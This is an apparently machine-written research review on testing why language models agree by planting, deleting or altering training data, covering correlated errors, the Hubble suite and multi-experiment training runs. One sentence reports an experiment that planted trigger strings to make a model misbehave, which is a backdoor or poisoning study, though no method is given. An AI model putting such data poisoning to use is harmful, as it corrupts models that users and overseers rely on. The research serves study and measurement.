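# Altering training data to test why language models agree

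## Why altering the training data can explain agreement between models

Language models get most of their factual content from the documents their developers train them on. Models from different companies often give the same answer to the same question. This may be because the answer is true and any competent model will arrive at it, or because the companies trained their models on much the same text. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by deliberately changing the training text. For example, they might add documents that give a country a false capital, then check whether the trained model answers with the false capital or the real one.

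The *corpus version* of a fact is the answer given in the altered training data, whether or not it is true. The *world version* is the true answer. The two mostly match in ordinary training data, so it is hard to tell from ordinary models which one produced an answer.

### The stages of training

Developers first pretrain the model. They run trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web, through the model and adjust its parameters so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next. This objective doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a false sentence shapes the parameters in the same way as a true one.

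Continued pretraining trains an already trained model on new documents with the same next-token objective. Developers often plan such a step and call it midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as a phase between pretraining and fine-tuning, shorter than the first and longer than the second. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and usually narrower dataset, such as instructions paired with good responses. Post-training consists of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which developers score a model's outputs and make the high-scoring ones more likely.

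The training stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model family, describes training in this sequence. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the token counts as 5.93 trillion for pretraining, 150 billion for midtraining and long-context training, and 45 billion for post-training.

### Why observed agreement leaves the cause open

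True statements about well-known facts also appear often in text. The web contains many sentences that name Paris as the capital of France and very few that name Lyon. A model that reproduced the most common completion would answer "Paris", and so would a model that favored true statements. If two models both answer "Paris", their agreement does not show whether either one favors true statements or reproduces the most common completion.

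Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, drew the problem as a causal graph. Facts in the world influence which names appear together in text, the text forms a dataset, and the dataset trains the model. In their example, a model given the prompt "Barack Obama was born in" might ignore the word "born" and answer with whichever place appears most often alongside Obama's name. Counts from the training data can show that the model's answers correlate with how often names appear together, but not that this frequency caused the answers, because the facts influence both.

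An early way around the difficulty was to ask questions that people often answer falsely, so that the truth differs from common opinion. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 such questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. It defines an *imitative falsehood* as a false answer that has high likelihood on the model's training distribution. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family, as one would expect if the falsehoods came from learning the training text more closely.

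Odd wording could have produced the same result, so Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these matched questions. Paraphrasing the original questions changed little. These results are decent but indirect evidence for imitation, because Lin and colleagues did not alter any training data. They had also selected 437 of the questions by discarding those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which can also select for weaknesses unrelated to imitation. They conceded that more "semantic" weaknesses were harder to rule out.

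The scores themselves are now out of date. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) replaced the multiple-choice version of the test in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, and Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) report in *Judging by the Cover* that contemporary models approach the human baseline on the new version. That result needs care, because a classifier that Namjoo and colleagues built from six surface features of the answers, such as negation and length, separated correct from incorrect answers with 68.9% accuracy without using the question. Post-training also makes the comparison with 2021 harder to interpret, because it reduces some of the common misconceptions that a pretrained model would repeat, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes.

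### How often models make the same mistake

Raw agreement rates are also hard to interpret because accurate models often agree simply by both being right. For example, two independent models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*).

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks only at questions that both models in a pair answered wrongly, and counts how often the two chose the same wrong option. The answers come from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm supplied the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each, and the leaderboard run by the model-sharing platform HuggingFace supplied those of 349 models to 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options.

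On Helm, pairs of models picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would give 33%. On HuggingFace, the average was 42.3%, against a chance baseline of 12.7%. Every HuggingFace pair exceeded the baseline, as did 97.5% of the Helm pairs.

Kim and colleagues then used regressions to find which shared traits went with shared errors. On HuggingFace, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of identical mistakes, and having the same base architecture added 7.6. Models of similar size also made more similar mistakes. On Helm, the same-developer effect was smaller, at 2.2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with a rise of about 5.5 points. On both leaderboards, more accurate models made more similar mistakes even after allowing for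 the other traits, and this effect was strongest when both models were accurate.

The regressions contain no measure of shared training text. A common developer or architecture may well be a proxy for it, particularly on HuggingFace, where many models are adapted from someone else's, but the regressions cannot separate the effect of shared text from the effects of everything else such models share. The listed traits also don't explain all of the agreement. A Google model, text-unicorn, and a model from the company Writer, Palmyra X v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Models could also agree without sharing any text, because some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and capable models may converge on the most tempting one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure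 treats all wrong options alike.

More recent studies have found the same pattern but have not established its cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes and found that each pair's errors had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. It suggested overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback, and similar architecture as possible causes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found confident errors shared between GPT and Claude models in a small exploratory test, and suggested flawed test questions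 as another possible cause.

### What can be learned about shared error from verdicts alone

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, made the role of shared error more exact. They had 15 models from five families judge fixed claims as true or false, and defined *false agreement* as the event that two models both accept the same false claim. If the first model accepts false claims at rate p₁ and the second at rate p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

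false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Two unrelated models with error rates p₁ and p₂ would both accept a fraction p₁p₂ of false claims. Any overlap beyond that is due to correlated errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, unrelated models would both accept 0.5% of false claims, while models whose errors overlapped fully would both accept 5%.

In one comparison of the models' text verdicts, Gorbett and colleagues first adjusted the decision thresholds because many of the models answered "yes" too readily. Pairs of models then jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims. The product of their error rates accounted for 9.3 percentage points of this, and correlation between their errors accounted for the other 4.0. This split does not identify a cause. Shared training text could raise both the error rates and the correlation, and so could claims that are hard for any model.

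The same formula explains why choosing models from different families reduces false agreement so little. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers fitted to the models' internal activations, in place of the text verdicts. With one type of probe, pairing models across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that when models grade other models' outputs, judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same provider. The fact that two models come from different developers is therefore weak evidence that their agreement is independent.

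Gorbett and colleagues also asked how much shared error an observer could detect without an answer key. They paired each claim with its complement, such as "61 is less than 72" with "61 is greater than 72." A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. Gorbett and colleagues call the rate at which this happens the *consistency floor*, because the rate of false agreement must be at least that high. But two models may also both accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their verdicts are then consistent, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that no unlabeled set of verdicts can distinguish this *shared flip* from agreement on the truth.

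If two models consistently absorbed the same false fact from their training data, the error would be a shared flip. An answer key would expose the error but not its source. Establishing the source requires changing the training data suspected of causing the error.

### Inserting, removing and altering text

Elazar and colleagues called retraining on altered data the classic way to show causation, but in 2022 they judged it "highly impractical" for large models. They instead estimated effects from existing data, which required them to assume their causal graph was correct. Researchers have since run several versions of the retraining experiment, which answer somewhat different questions.

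Experimenters can *insert* text by writing new documents, called planted documents, and mixing them into the training data. Each occurrence of a fact or text during training is an exposure, and the number of exposures is the dose. If the planted fact is about an invented person, the data contains no true version to compete with it, so the test measures only whether the model learns the planted text. If the planted fact contradicts a real one, the data still contains the true statements, and the outcome may depend on how many true and planted statements there are.

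Experimenters can also delete the documents that state a fact before they train the model. A drop in correct answers then indicates that the model depended on those documents. A result with no drop is harder to interpret, because the model may have derived the answer from related facts, or the filter may have missed some statements of the fact.

The third option is to *alter* text by rewriting true statements as false ones while keeping their number and other wording the same. In principle this is the cleanest test, because it changes truth but not frequency. Separating the two matters because, as *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) observes, frequency predicts factual accuracy but does not explain why training would favor a true answer over an equally frequent false one. In practice an alteration is rarely complete. Even if a corpus consistently gives the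 wrong capital for a country, its train timetables and embassy addresses may still point to the right one.

Experimenters can make any of these changes at any stage of training, and the stage affects what the result means. Ten million planted tokens would have a token share (planted tokens divided by all training tokens) of about 0.0002% in a pretraining run the size of Olmo 3's and about 0.02% in Olmo 3's post-training, more than a hundred times as much. By post-training, a model has also already learned the world version, so the experiment tests whether new text can displace it. Late interventions, such as synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), are far cheaper. SDF trains an existing model further on many machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true. But web text reaches commercial models mainly through pretraining, so interventions there give more direct evidence about why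 those models agree.

At any stage of training, the altered model needs a matched control, which is a model trained in the same way but without the alteration, or with true statements in its place. A model may repeat the planted falsehood for reasons unrelated to the planted text, such as guessing among a few options or learning a popular falsehood from the rest of the data. Further training can also change how a model answers questions in general, and a control trained on true statements in the same format accounts for that change. The two models should also have the same architecture, the same amount of training and, where possible, the same order of remaining data. Studies of finished models can seldom determine whether a model memorized a sentence because it was simple or because it was repeated, so *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) uses matched pairs of models.

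### Measuring adoption and agreement

The *adoption rate* is how often a model gives the corpus version when tested. The effect of the intervention is the difference that the altered data makes to it:

adoption effect = adoption rate of the altered model − adoption rate of the control model

If an altered model gives a false answer 85% of the time, and its control gives the same answer 40% of the time because it is a common misconception, the planted text accounts for only 45 percentage points of the altered model's rate.

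The *agreement rate* is how often two models give the same answer to the same question. Write pᵢ(a) for the probability that model i gives answer a to a particular question, and pⱼ(a) for the corresponding probability for model j. The two models agree on answer a with probability pᵢ(a) × pⱼ(a), and adding up over all possible answers gives:

expected agreement = Σₐ pᵢ(a) × pⱼ(a)

The formula assumes that, for a given question, the models draw their answers independently. The models can still be related. If both learned from the same text, their probabilities already reflect that and will peak on the same answer. Goel and colleagues average this sum over questions to get the observed agreement in their similarity metric.

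A hypothetical question has four options: the true answer (the world version), a false answer that the experimenters planted in the training data (the corpus version), and two other wrong answers. A control model gives the true answer 90% of the time and splits the remaining 10% evenly among the other three options. An altered model gives the corpus version 85% of the time, the true answer 9%, and each of the other two options 3%. The last three columns of the table show the probability that two models both give each answer.

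| Answer | Control model | Altered model | Two controls | Two altered | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World version | 90% | 9% | 81.0% | 0.8% | 8.1% |
| Corpus version | 3.3% | 85% | 0.1% | 72.3% | 2.8% |
| Third option | 3.3% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Fourth option | 3.3% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| **Expected agreement** | | | **81%** | **73%** | **11%** |

The adoption effect is 85% minus 3.3%, or about 82 percentage points. Agreement between models with the same training data falls only from 81% to 73%, and this drop is unrelated to truth. It occurs because the altered models give their favored answer slightly less consistently than the controls give theirs. If the altered models had given the corpus version 90% of the time and spread the rest evenly, the two agreement rates would have been identical. Agreement therefore stays high when the favored answer changes from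 true to false, and an observer without an answer key could not tell which pair of models was right.

The crossed comparison, between one altered model and one control, reveals the cause. If truth fixed the models' answers regardless of their training data, these two models would still agree about 81% of the time. They agree 11% of the time, so changing the data must have changed the answer, at least for this fact and this amount of altered data.

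This comparison is still needed even with an accuracy-adjusted metric. On the metric of Goel and colleagues, 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. If every question in a test had the probabilities in the table, the two controls would score 0 and the two altered models about 0.63. That score would correctly reflect a shared error, but two unaltered models that both chose a tempting wrong option would get the same score. Here, the control model mostly chose the true option from the same four, which rules out a tempting wrong option as the explanation.

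Agreement rates are harder to interpret when a model only partly adopts the planted falsehood. Suppose that after a weaker dose of the planted text, the altered model gives the truth 60% of the time, the falsehood 34%, and each of the other options 3%. Two such models agree on 48% of draws, while one of them agrees with a control on 55%. The planted text has shifted about 31 points of probability to the falsehood, but in the altered pair its effect looks like ordinary disagreement.

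## Hubble: models trained with and without planted text

Hubble is a suite of openly released language models that Wei and colleagues trained to study memorization. Some of the models were pretrained on data containing planted texts, and each of the main ones has a matched control trained without them. The suite addresses the practical risks that models reproduce copyrighted books, reveal personal details, or score well on tests because the answers leaked into their training data. The planted text is the only deliberate difference between the two models in a pair, so the design is close to what a study of agreement between models would need, though agreement was not one of Hubble's subjects.

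### Building the matched pairs

The planted texts include passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies of invented people, extracts from court records, chat logs, and questions from standard tests with their correct answers. One reads "Question: Who is the author of Holiday? Answer: Philip Barry."

Wei and colleagues took their base corpus from DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages, and first removed text that would have given the models extra exposure to the planted material. For longer planted texts, they deleted any web document that overlapped heavily with one. Test questions are often so short that this would have removed too many documents, so they instead dropped any question that already appeared word for word in the corpus. The cleaning removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the total. Because it looked only for matching wording, a page that named the author of *Holiday*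 in a different sentence would have stayed in.

They then assigned each text at random to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, using fewer different counts for the smaller datasets. Higher counts went to fewer texts. For every text with 256 copies, about ten had one copy and 28 had none. Because the assignment was random, the texts with 256 copies are on average like the texts with none, so a difference in the model's behavior on the two groups must come from the copies.

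Models train on fixed-length sequences, here 2,048 tokens, that contain several documents separated by end markers. To plant a copy, the experimenters picked a sequence from the control model's training data, inserted the text between two documents, and trimmed the sequence back to its original length. No sequence received more than one planted text, and no planted text continued into the next sequence. The altered model therefore trained on almost the same web text as its control, in almost the same order.

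The core suite has eight models, one for each combination of two model sizes (1 billion or 8 billion parameters), two corpus sizes (100 billion or 500 billion tokens), and two versions of the data (with or without planted text). Wei and colleagues call the version with planted text *perturbed* and the version without it *standard*; models trained on them correspond to altered and control models, respectively. The smaller corpus is the first 100 billion tokens of the larger one. The planted copies total 79.9 million tokens in 818,000 sequences, or about 98 tokens per copy. They make up 0.08% of the tokens in the smaller corpus and 0.016% in the larger one.

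The planted text had little effect on the models' general ability. For example, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens with planted text and its control both scored 72% on a test of easy science questions.

### Two kinds of control

Hubble allows two comparisons for each planted text. Researchers can compare the altered model with the control model, or compare the altered model's results on the planted text with its results on similar texts that were randomly assigned zero copies.

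Comparing an altered model with the control model can give a different answer from comparing planted biographies with zero-copy ones. The invented biographies all follow one template, and the altered models predicted even the zero-copy biographies better than the control models did, because they had learned the template from the other biographies. The comparison with the control model counts this as an effect of the planted text, while the comparison with zero-copy biographies measures only what the model learned about a particular person.

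Training separate control models would be hard to avoid. Wei and colleagues tried three methods of *unlearning*, which adjust a trained model to erase chosen material. They used each method to try to erase half of the texts with 256 copies while keeping the other half. No method reduced the model's memory of the first half to the control's level without also damaging its memory of the second. An experimenter who has only an altered model therefore can't reliably recover what it would have been without the planted text.

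### The number of copies and the size of the model

The simplest test of memory uses the model's loss, which is lower for text the model predicts better. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen planted text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen zero-copy text of the same kind. A value of 0.5 means the copies had no effect on this measure, and 1 means every planted text has a lower loss than every zero-copy text. All the models in the table were trained on 500 billion tokens. "Test questions" are from MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects.

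| Planted text | Parameters | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 8 billion | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Biographies | 1 billion | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Test questions | 8 billion | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Test questions | 1 billion | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Passages from little-read books | 8 billion | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
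| Passages from little-read books | 1 billion | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

The 8-billion-parameter control model, which was not trained on these texts, scored between 0.46 and 0.55 on the same comparisons. The smaller altered model needed about four times as many copies as the larger one to reach a similar score on biographies and book passages, and more than four times as many on test questions. Among models with about 1 billion parameters, those with more layers memorized slightly more.

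A single copy has almost no effect in the table. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying how models change during training, cites Hubble as support for the view that verbatim memorization requires substantial repetition. However, the number of copies needed depends on the test. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, 4 copies had a clear effect on the loss. When Wei and colleagues instead gave the model the first 50 tokens and checked whether it continued the passage exactly, they saw no effect until 16 copies.

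### Dilution in a larger corpus

On nearly all tasks, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion when the planted text appeared the same number of times. Wei and colleagues call this *dilution*. The larger corpus contains five times as much other text, and the copies are further apart. A text with 256 copies appeared about once every 190 parameter updates in the shorter run, and about once every 930 in the longer one.

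Hubble concludes that a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus determines how well models memorize it. This is somewhat stronger than the experiment supports. The experiment compares equal numbers of copies in two corpora of different sizes, which shows that the number of copies alone is not enough to predict memorization. Showing that relative frequency is enough would also require finding equal memorization at equal relative frequencies, for example with 16 copies in the smaller corpus and 80 in the larger.

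Dilution in a larger corpus makes it less likely that a few shared documents explain much of the agreement between commercial models. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, 30 times Hubble's larger corpus. But commercial models also often have far more than 8 billion parameters, and larger models memorize text from fewer copies. Hubble did not test sizes large enough to show which effect is stronger.

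### When the copies appear

Six more models, each with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, received the planted texts during only part of pretraining. One received them in the first half, one in the second half, and the other four each in a different quarter.

When all the copies came in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized the texts. Wei and colleagues tested the models every 2,000 updates on texts with 256 copies and found that memorization rose while the copies were arriving, peaked when they ended, and then decayed. When all the copies came in the last quarter, the final model recalled more than the ordinary altered model, which had received copies throughout training.

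These runs also show that relative frequency can't fully explain memorization. Every run had the same number of copies and the same token share, but the results ranged from no lasting memorization to more than usual.

The forgetting result suggests that an answer a model still gives at the end of pretraining usually depends on text that kept recurring or came late. Two developers could therefore have trained on the same early documents without those documents still affecting their models' answers. This is less likely for facts that many web pages repeat, because developers normally shuffle their data, so such facts keep appearing throughout the run.

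### Recalling details about invented people

The biographies show what a model can do with planted facts beyond recognizing the text. Each gives an invented person's nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and a long identification code.

In the easiest test, the prompt gives the rest of the biography and the model chooses the missing detail from ten candidates, or fifteen for email addresses. On tests with this much context, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was close to 100% accurate when its training data included only 16 copies of the biography. Accuracy fell considerably when the prompt gave only the person's name.

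Results also differed between details. The models could produce the identification code when given the preceding text, but when given only the name, they continued with a generic statement. A single adoption rate for the biography would hide these differences, because a model can reproduce one planted fact from a document and miss another.

The control models guessed nationality from names with some success, because Wei and colleagues had chosen names plausible for each country. Two models could therefore agree on an invented person's nationality even if neither had seen the planted biography.

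Results were weaker for chat logs. The planted logs never included an explicit profile of the speaker, such as a dancer who dislikes country music, but a reader could infer it from the conversation. Given a username, the models picked the right profile out of ten about as often as random guessing would. Given a profile, they picked the right username at most 34% of the time, for logs with 64 copies.

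### Test questions and their wording

In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy was enough to raise accuracy on three of the planted tests: PopQA, a set of factual questions, and HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday reasoning. This is compatible with the weak traces of single copies in the table above, because those figures come from the larger corpus, and because a small change in probability can decide which answer a model picks when two are almost equally likely.

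The gains were mostly limited to the planted questions. On zero-copy questions from the same tests, the altered models did no better than their controls, apart from small improvements on PopQA and some versions of HellaSwag.

What the models learned from planted WinoGrande questions did not transfer between formats. Each question has a blank and two candidate answers, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too big." Wei and colleagues planted some questions as complete sentences with the blank filled in, and others as multiple-choice questions followed by the right choice. For questions planted as multiple choice but tested as complete sentences, accuracy even fell as the number of copies rose.

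Each WinoGrande question also has a near-identical partner with the opposite answer. In the example, changing "big" to "small" makes the suitcase the right answer. Only one question of each pair went into the training data. The altered models did worse on the partners of planted questions than on questions with no planted partner, perhaps because the planted sentence, though true, made its answer more probable for both questions. Two models trained on the same sentence would therefore tend to get the same partner question wrong.

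### Planting paraphrases instead of exact copies

Different web pages often state the same fact in different words, so Wei and colleagues trained two more altered models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. For these models, they used a language model to reword every copy of the biographies and the MMLU questions, so that a text with 64 copies appeared in 64 different wordings. An automatic check confirmed that each reworded biography still contained every detail.

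On the easiest biography test, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 100% when trained on exact copies and 89% when trained on paraphrases. But when the prompt contained only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases chose the right details more often for biographies planted many times. Varied wording seems to have produced knowledge that depends less on the surrounding text. The smaller model trained on paraphrases had more trouble and could not generate the details in its own words.

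MMLU gave the opposite result, with both paraphrase models scoring at chance on the original questions. This may be due more to the models than to paraphrasing. The 8-billion-parameter control model trained on 100 billion tokens scored only 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so models of this kind could barely handle the test's format.

These results limit what rewording a question can show about why two models agree. If the models agree on a question in one format but not in another, they may both have memorized it. But if they agree even after the question is reworded, shared text could still be the cause, since training on paraphrased biographies also produced answers that persisted across rewordings.

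### Checking that the planted texts don't affect one another

Each altered model combines many experiments, so a text planted 256 times might affect how the model handles an unrelated text planted only once. Wei and colleagues checked for this by training three more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. One had only the copyright texts planted in its training data, one only the private details, and one only the test questions. Each behaved like the model with all three types when tested on its own type.

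This check suggests little interference between the three types, at least at the smaller size, but it does not rule out interference within a type. That happened with ELLie, a planted test of sentences with omitted words. ELLie contains groups of questions that share a first sentence, and random assignment gave questions in the same group different copy counts. Because the altered models had seen related questions, they scored above 50% on questions with zero copies, while the control models scored near 0%. Wei and colleagues judged ELLie unusable for studying dilution.

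The same problem could arise whenever experimenters plant facts about the real world. A model that learns a false capital for a country may also change its answers about that country's parliament or embassies, so those answers could no longer be used as an unaffected comparison.

### Pairs of equivalent wordings

The part of Hubble most relevant to agreement uses pairs of sentences that mean the same thing. Wei and colleagues took the pairs from two existing collections, MRPC, which draws on news, and PAWS, which draws on Wikipedia and the question site Quora. They planted one randomly chosen sentence from each pair and held out the other. After training, they counted how often the model gave the planted sentence a higher probability than the held-out one.

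The world version can't explain why a model would favor the planted wording, because the two sentences in each pair are either both true or both false.

Models do have preferences of their own, because one sentence may be shorter or more natural. Random assignment takes care of this. The planted sentence is the one that a control model would have preferred in about half of the pairs, so a control model should choose the planted wording about 50% of the time. Suppose that planting a sentence never makes it less likely to win, and let q be the share of initially disfavored sentences that planting turns into winners. Then:

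rate of choosing the planted wording = ½ + ½q

For example, if an altered model chooses the planted wording in 75% of pairs, the adoption effect is 25 percentage points out of a possible 50. Planting has then reversed half of the preferences for the other wording.

The altered models began to prefer the planted wording with as few as 4 copies in the training data. Correcting for sentence length made little difference. This is clean evidence that a few exposures during pretraining can determine which of two options a model prefers when nothing else favors either.

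However, this result is evidence about wording rather than belief, because a model can prefer one phrasing of a headline without accepting a claim it would otherwise have rejected. The rest of the corpus also did not repeat the other wording hundreds of times, whereas a false statement about a well-known fact would have to compete with many true ones.

Most of Hubble's other texts also don't test whether a model would choose a planted claim over a real-world fact. The biographies describe people who don't exist, so there are no facts for them to contradict. The planted test questions come with correct answers, so they agree with the facts. The book passages make no claim for the model to accept or reject. The suite shows how many copies a model needs to learn a text, but not how many it would need to prefer a falsehood to a fact it already knows. Other experiments have planted false documents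 to test this directly.

### Measuring agreement with the released models

Allegro Lab, the research group that hosts Hubble, has released the models, their training data and their intermediate checkpoints. Each core model trained on 100 billion tokens has 52 checkpoints, and each one trained on 500 billion has 243. Anyone could therefore calculate agreement rates without training a new model.

The wording pairs would make the best test. Suppose that two control models prefer the same sentence in 80% of pairs because both favor the more natural phrasing. If two altered models always chose the planted wording, they would agree on 100% of pairs. An altered model and a control would agree on only 50%, because the planted wording was picked at random from each pair. If the copies had no effect, all three rates would be 80%. Repeating the calculation at each number of copies would show how many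 are needed before the rates differ.

The models with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens suit this best, because they include more than one altered model of the same size. The full altered model and the one with only copyright texts were trained on the planted wordings. The control model, the one with only private details and the one with only test questions were not. This gives one pair in which both models were trained on the planted wordings, three pairs in which neither was, and six pairs in which only one was.

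Even this comparison would have two gaps. All of the models trained on the same web text, so their agreement on everything else would be weak evidence about models from different companies. Also, no model received the opposite wording from each pair. Comparing two models trained on opposite planted wordings would be a stronger test, since the same amount of planted text should then make them disagree.

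Wei and colleagues report how often each model chose the planted wording, but not how often two models chose the same wording. No one seems to have published agreement rates for the suite. The closest work is *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, in which Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the two 8-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens, question by question, on several of the planted tests. To correct test scores inflated by leaked answers, they treat the control model's result on each question as what the altered model would have achieved without the leak.

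The two models gave similar predictions on questions that neither had seen, but they still "occasionally disagree", which Wei, Li and colleagues attribute to randomness in training. They removed this disagreement from their simulations by using the control model's results for all the unplanted questions. A study of agreement would need to keep it as a baseline for measuring how much the planted text increases disagreement. Such a study would also have to record which answer each model chose. Their analysis records only whether the answer was right, so two different wrong answers to a four-option question would look the same.

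## Documents planted in single runs and twin runs

Hubble's method takes a lot of compute because each control model needs its own full pretraining run. Three other studies reduced the compute needed. One put ten unrelated experiments into a single run, one used a developer's published run as its control, and one used models small enough that its two authors could train 32 of them. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that such savings usually depend on extra assumptions, some of which can't be tested.

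### Ten experiments in one training run

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), on the first 210 billion tokens of its original training data. They changed 3.7 billion of those tokens, or 1.8%, to run ten experiments at once. Some experiments added math problems, leaked test answers or texts about invented subjects. Another planted trigger strings that made the model misbehave, and one removed passages to see whether the model could still reproduce them.

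The control was AI2's own model, which started from the same random weights and trained on the same batches in the same order. AI2 had trained it for much longer, so Bordt and Pawelczyk took its checkpoint from update 90,000 and lowered the learning rate to zero over 10,000 more updates, as they did in the altered run. The altered model has 1.5 billion parameters and took 15 days to train on eight GPUs. Bordt and Pawelczyk also trained altered models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

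The experiments had little effect on general ability. On 10,000 test questions that Bordt and Pawelczyk had kept out of the training data, the altered model scored 55.15% and the control 55.51%.

### Adjusting the dose until the model knows a fact

Most planting experiments fix the number of copies in advance and then measure what the model learned. In one of their ten experiments, Bordt and Pawelczyk instead chose how well the model should know a set of facts and adjusted the number of copies during training to reach that level.

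They started with four texts about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and used a language model to paraphrase each text 10,000 times. They also wrote four questions about each text, specific enough that a model could hardly answer them without having seen it. Every 1,000 updates, an algorithm measured the probability that the model gave to the right answers and compared it with a target that rose steadily from zero:

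target at update s = 0.08 × s / (total number of updates)

The algorithm doubled the number of paraphrases in the next 1,000 updates if the measured probability was more than 5% below the target, and halved it if the probability was more than 5% above. At update 10,000 of 100,000, for example, the target was 0.008, so a measured probability of 0.006 would have doubled the number of paraphrases. Doubling and halving caused large swings, so from update 19,000 Bordt and Pawelczyk limited each change to 256 paraphrases, and later to 64.

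The final probability was 0.05, somewhat short of the target, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. Bordt and Pawelczyk describe this as successful acquisition. That is fair in that a model without the planted texts would get almost none right, but the altered model still got most of them wrong.

Reaching this level took 26 million planted tokens, a token share of 0.012%, or about 0.003% for each of the four texts. Bordt and Pawelczyk do not say how many exposures each text had, but it would be roughly 13,000 to 22,000 if the paraphrases averaged 300 to 500 tokens.

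This is probably well above the minimum. Because the target began rising at the start of the run, much of the planted text kept the model from forgetting what it had already learned. An experimenter who cared only about the final model could have planted the texts late. Bordt and Pawelczyk add that the machine-written paraphrases may have been less informative than natural text. As with Hubble's biographies, the invented subjects had no real-world version to compete with the planted one.

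### Leaked answers and removed passages

Two of the other experiments are relevant to agreement between models. In the first, Bordt and Pawelczyk planted test questions with their correct answers. Four copies raised accuracy on the planted questions by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19 percentage points.

Bordt and Pawelczyk planted another group of questions only early in the run, between roughly 30 and 60 billion tokens. Most of the effect was gone by the end, but it was still statistically significant for questions with 144 copies. In Hubble, even 256 copies left no lasting memory when they all came in the first quarter of training. The two results may not conflict, because Bordt and Pawelczyk also found a significant effect for questions with the fewest copies but none for those in between, and they suspect that the groups of questions differed from the start.

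In the second experiment, they looked for passages that AI2's model could continue word for word, many of them software licenses and other boilerplate. They deleted every exact occurrence of 1,000 such passages from the altered model's training data. The altered model still completed 74.4% of the passages word for word, presumably because the data still contained many near-copies. Two models can therefore produce identical text even if one never trained on that exact text.

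### Testing for interactions between experiments

Putting ten experiments into one run saves nine runs only if the experiments do not affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk call a set of experiments *independent* if the outcome of each has the same distribution whether or not any of the others are present. Checking for independence directly would require the separate training runs that the method is meant to avoid.

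They approximate the check with *continual pretraining dependence testing*. It starts from a saved checkpoint and trains it for only 100 more updates, with data from one experiment replacing about 1% of the tokens. They then measure the outcomes of all the experiments, including those whose data the model did not receive. Repeating this for each experiment gives a table of effects:

effect of experiment j on outcome i = outcome i after training on j's data − outcome i without any planted data

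Entries where i and j are the same show that an experiment affects its own outcome, as intended. Large entries elsewhere indicate interactions. A final row shows the outcomes after training on data from all the experiments together.

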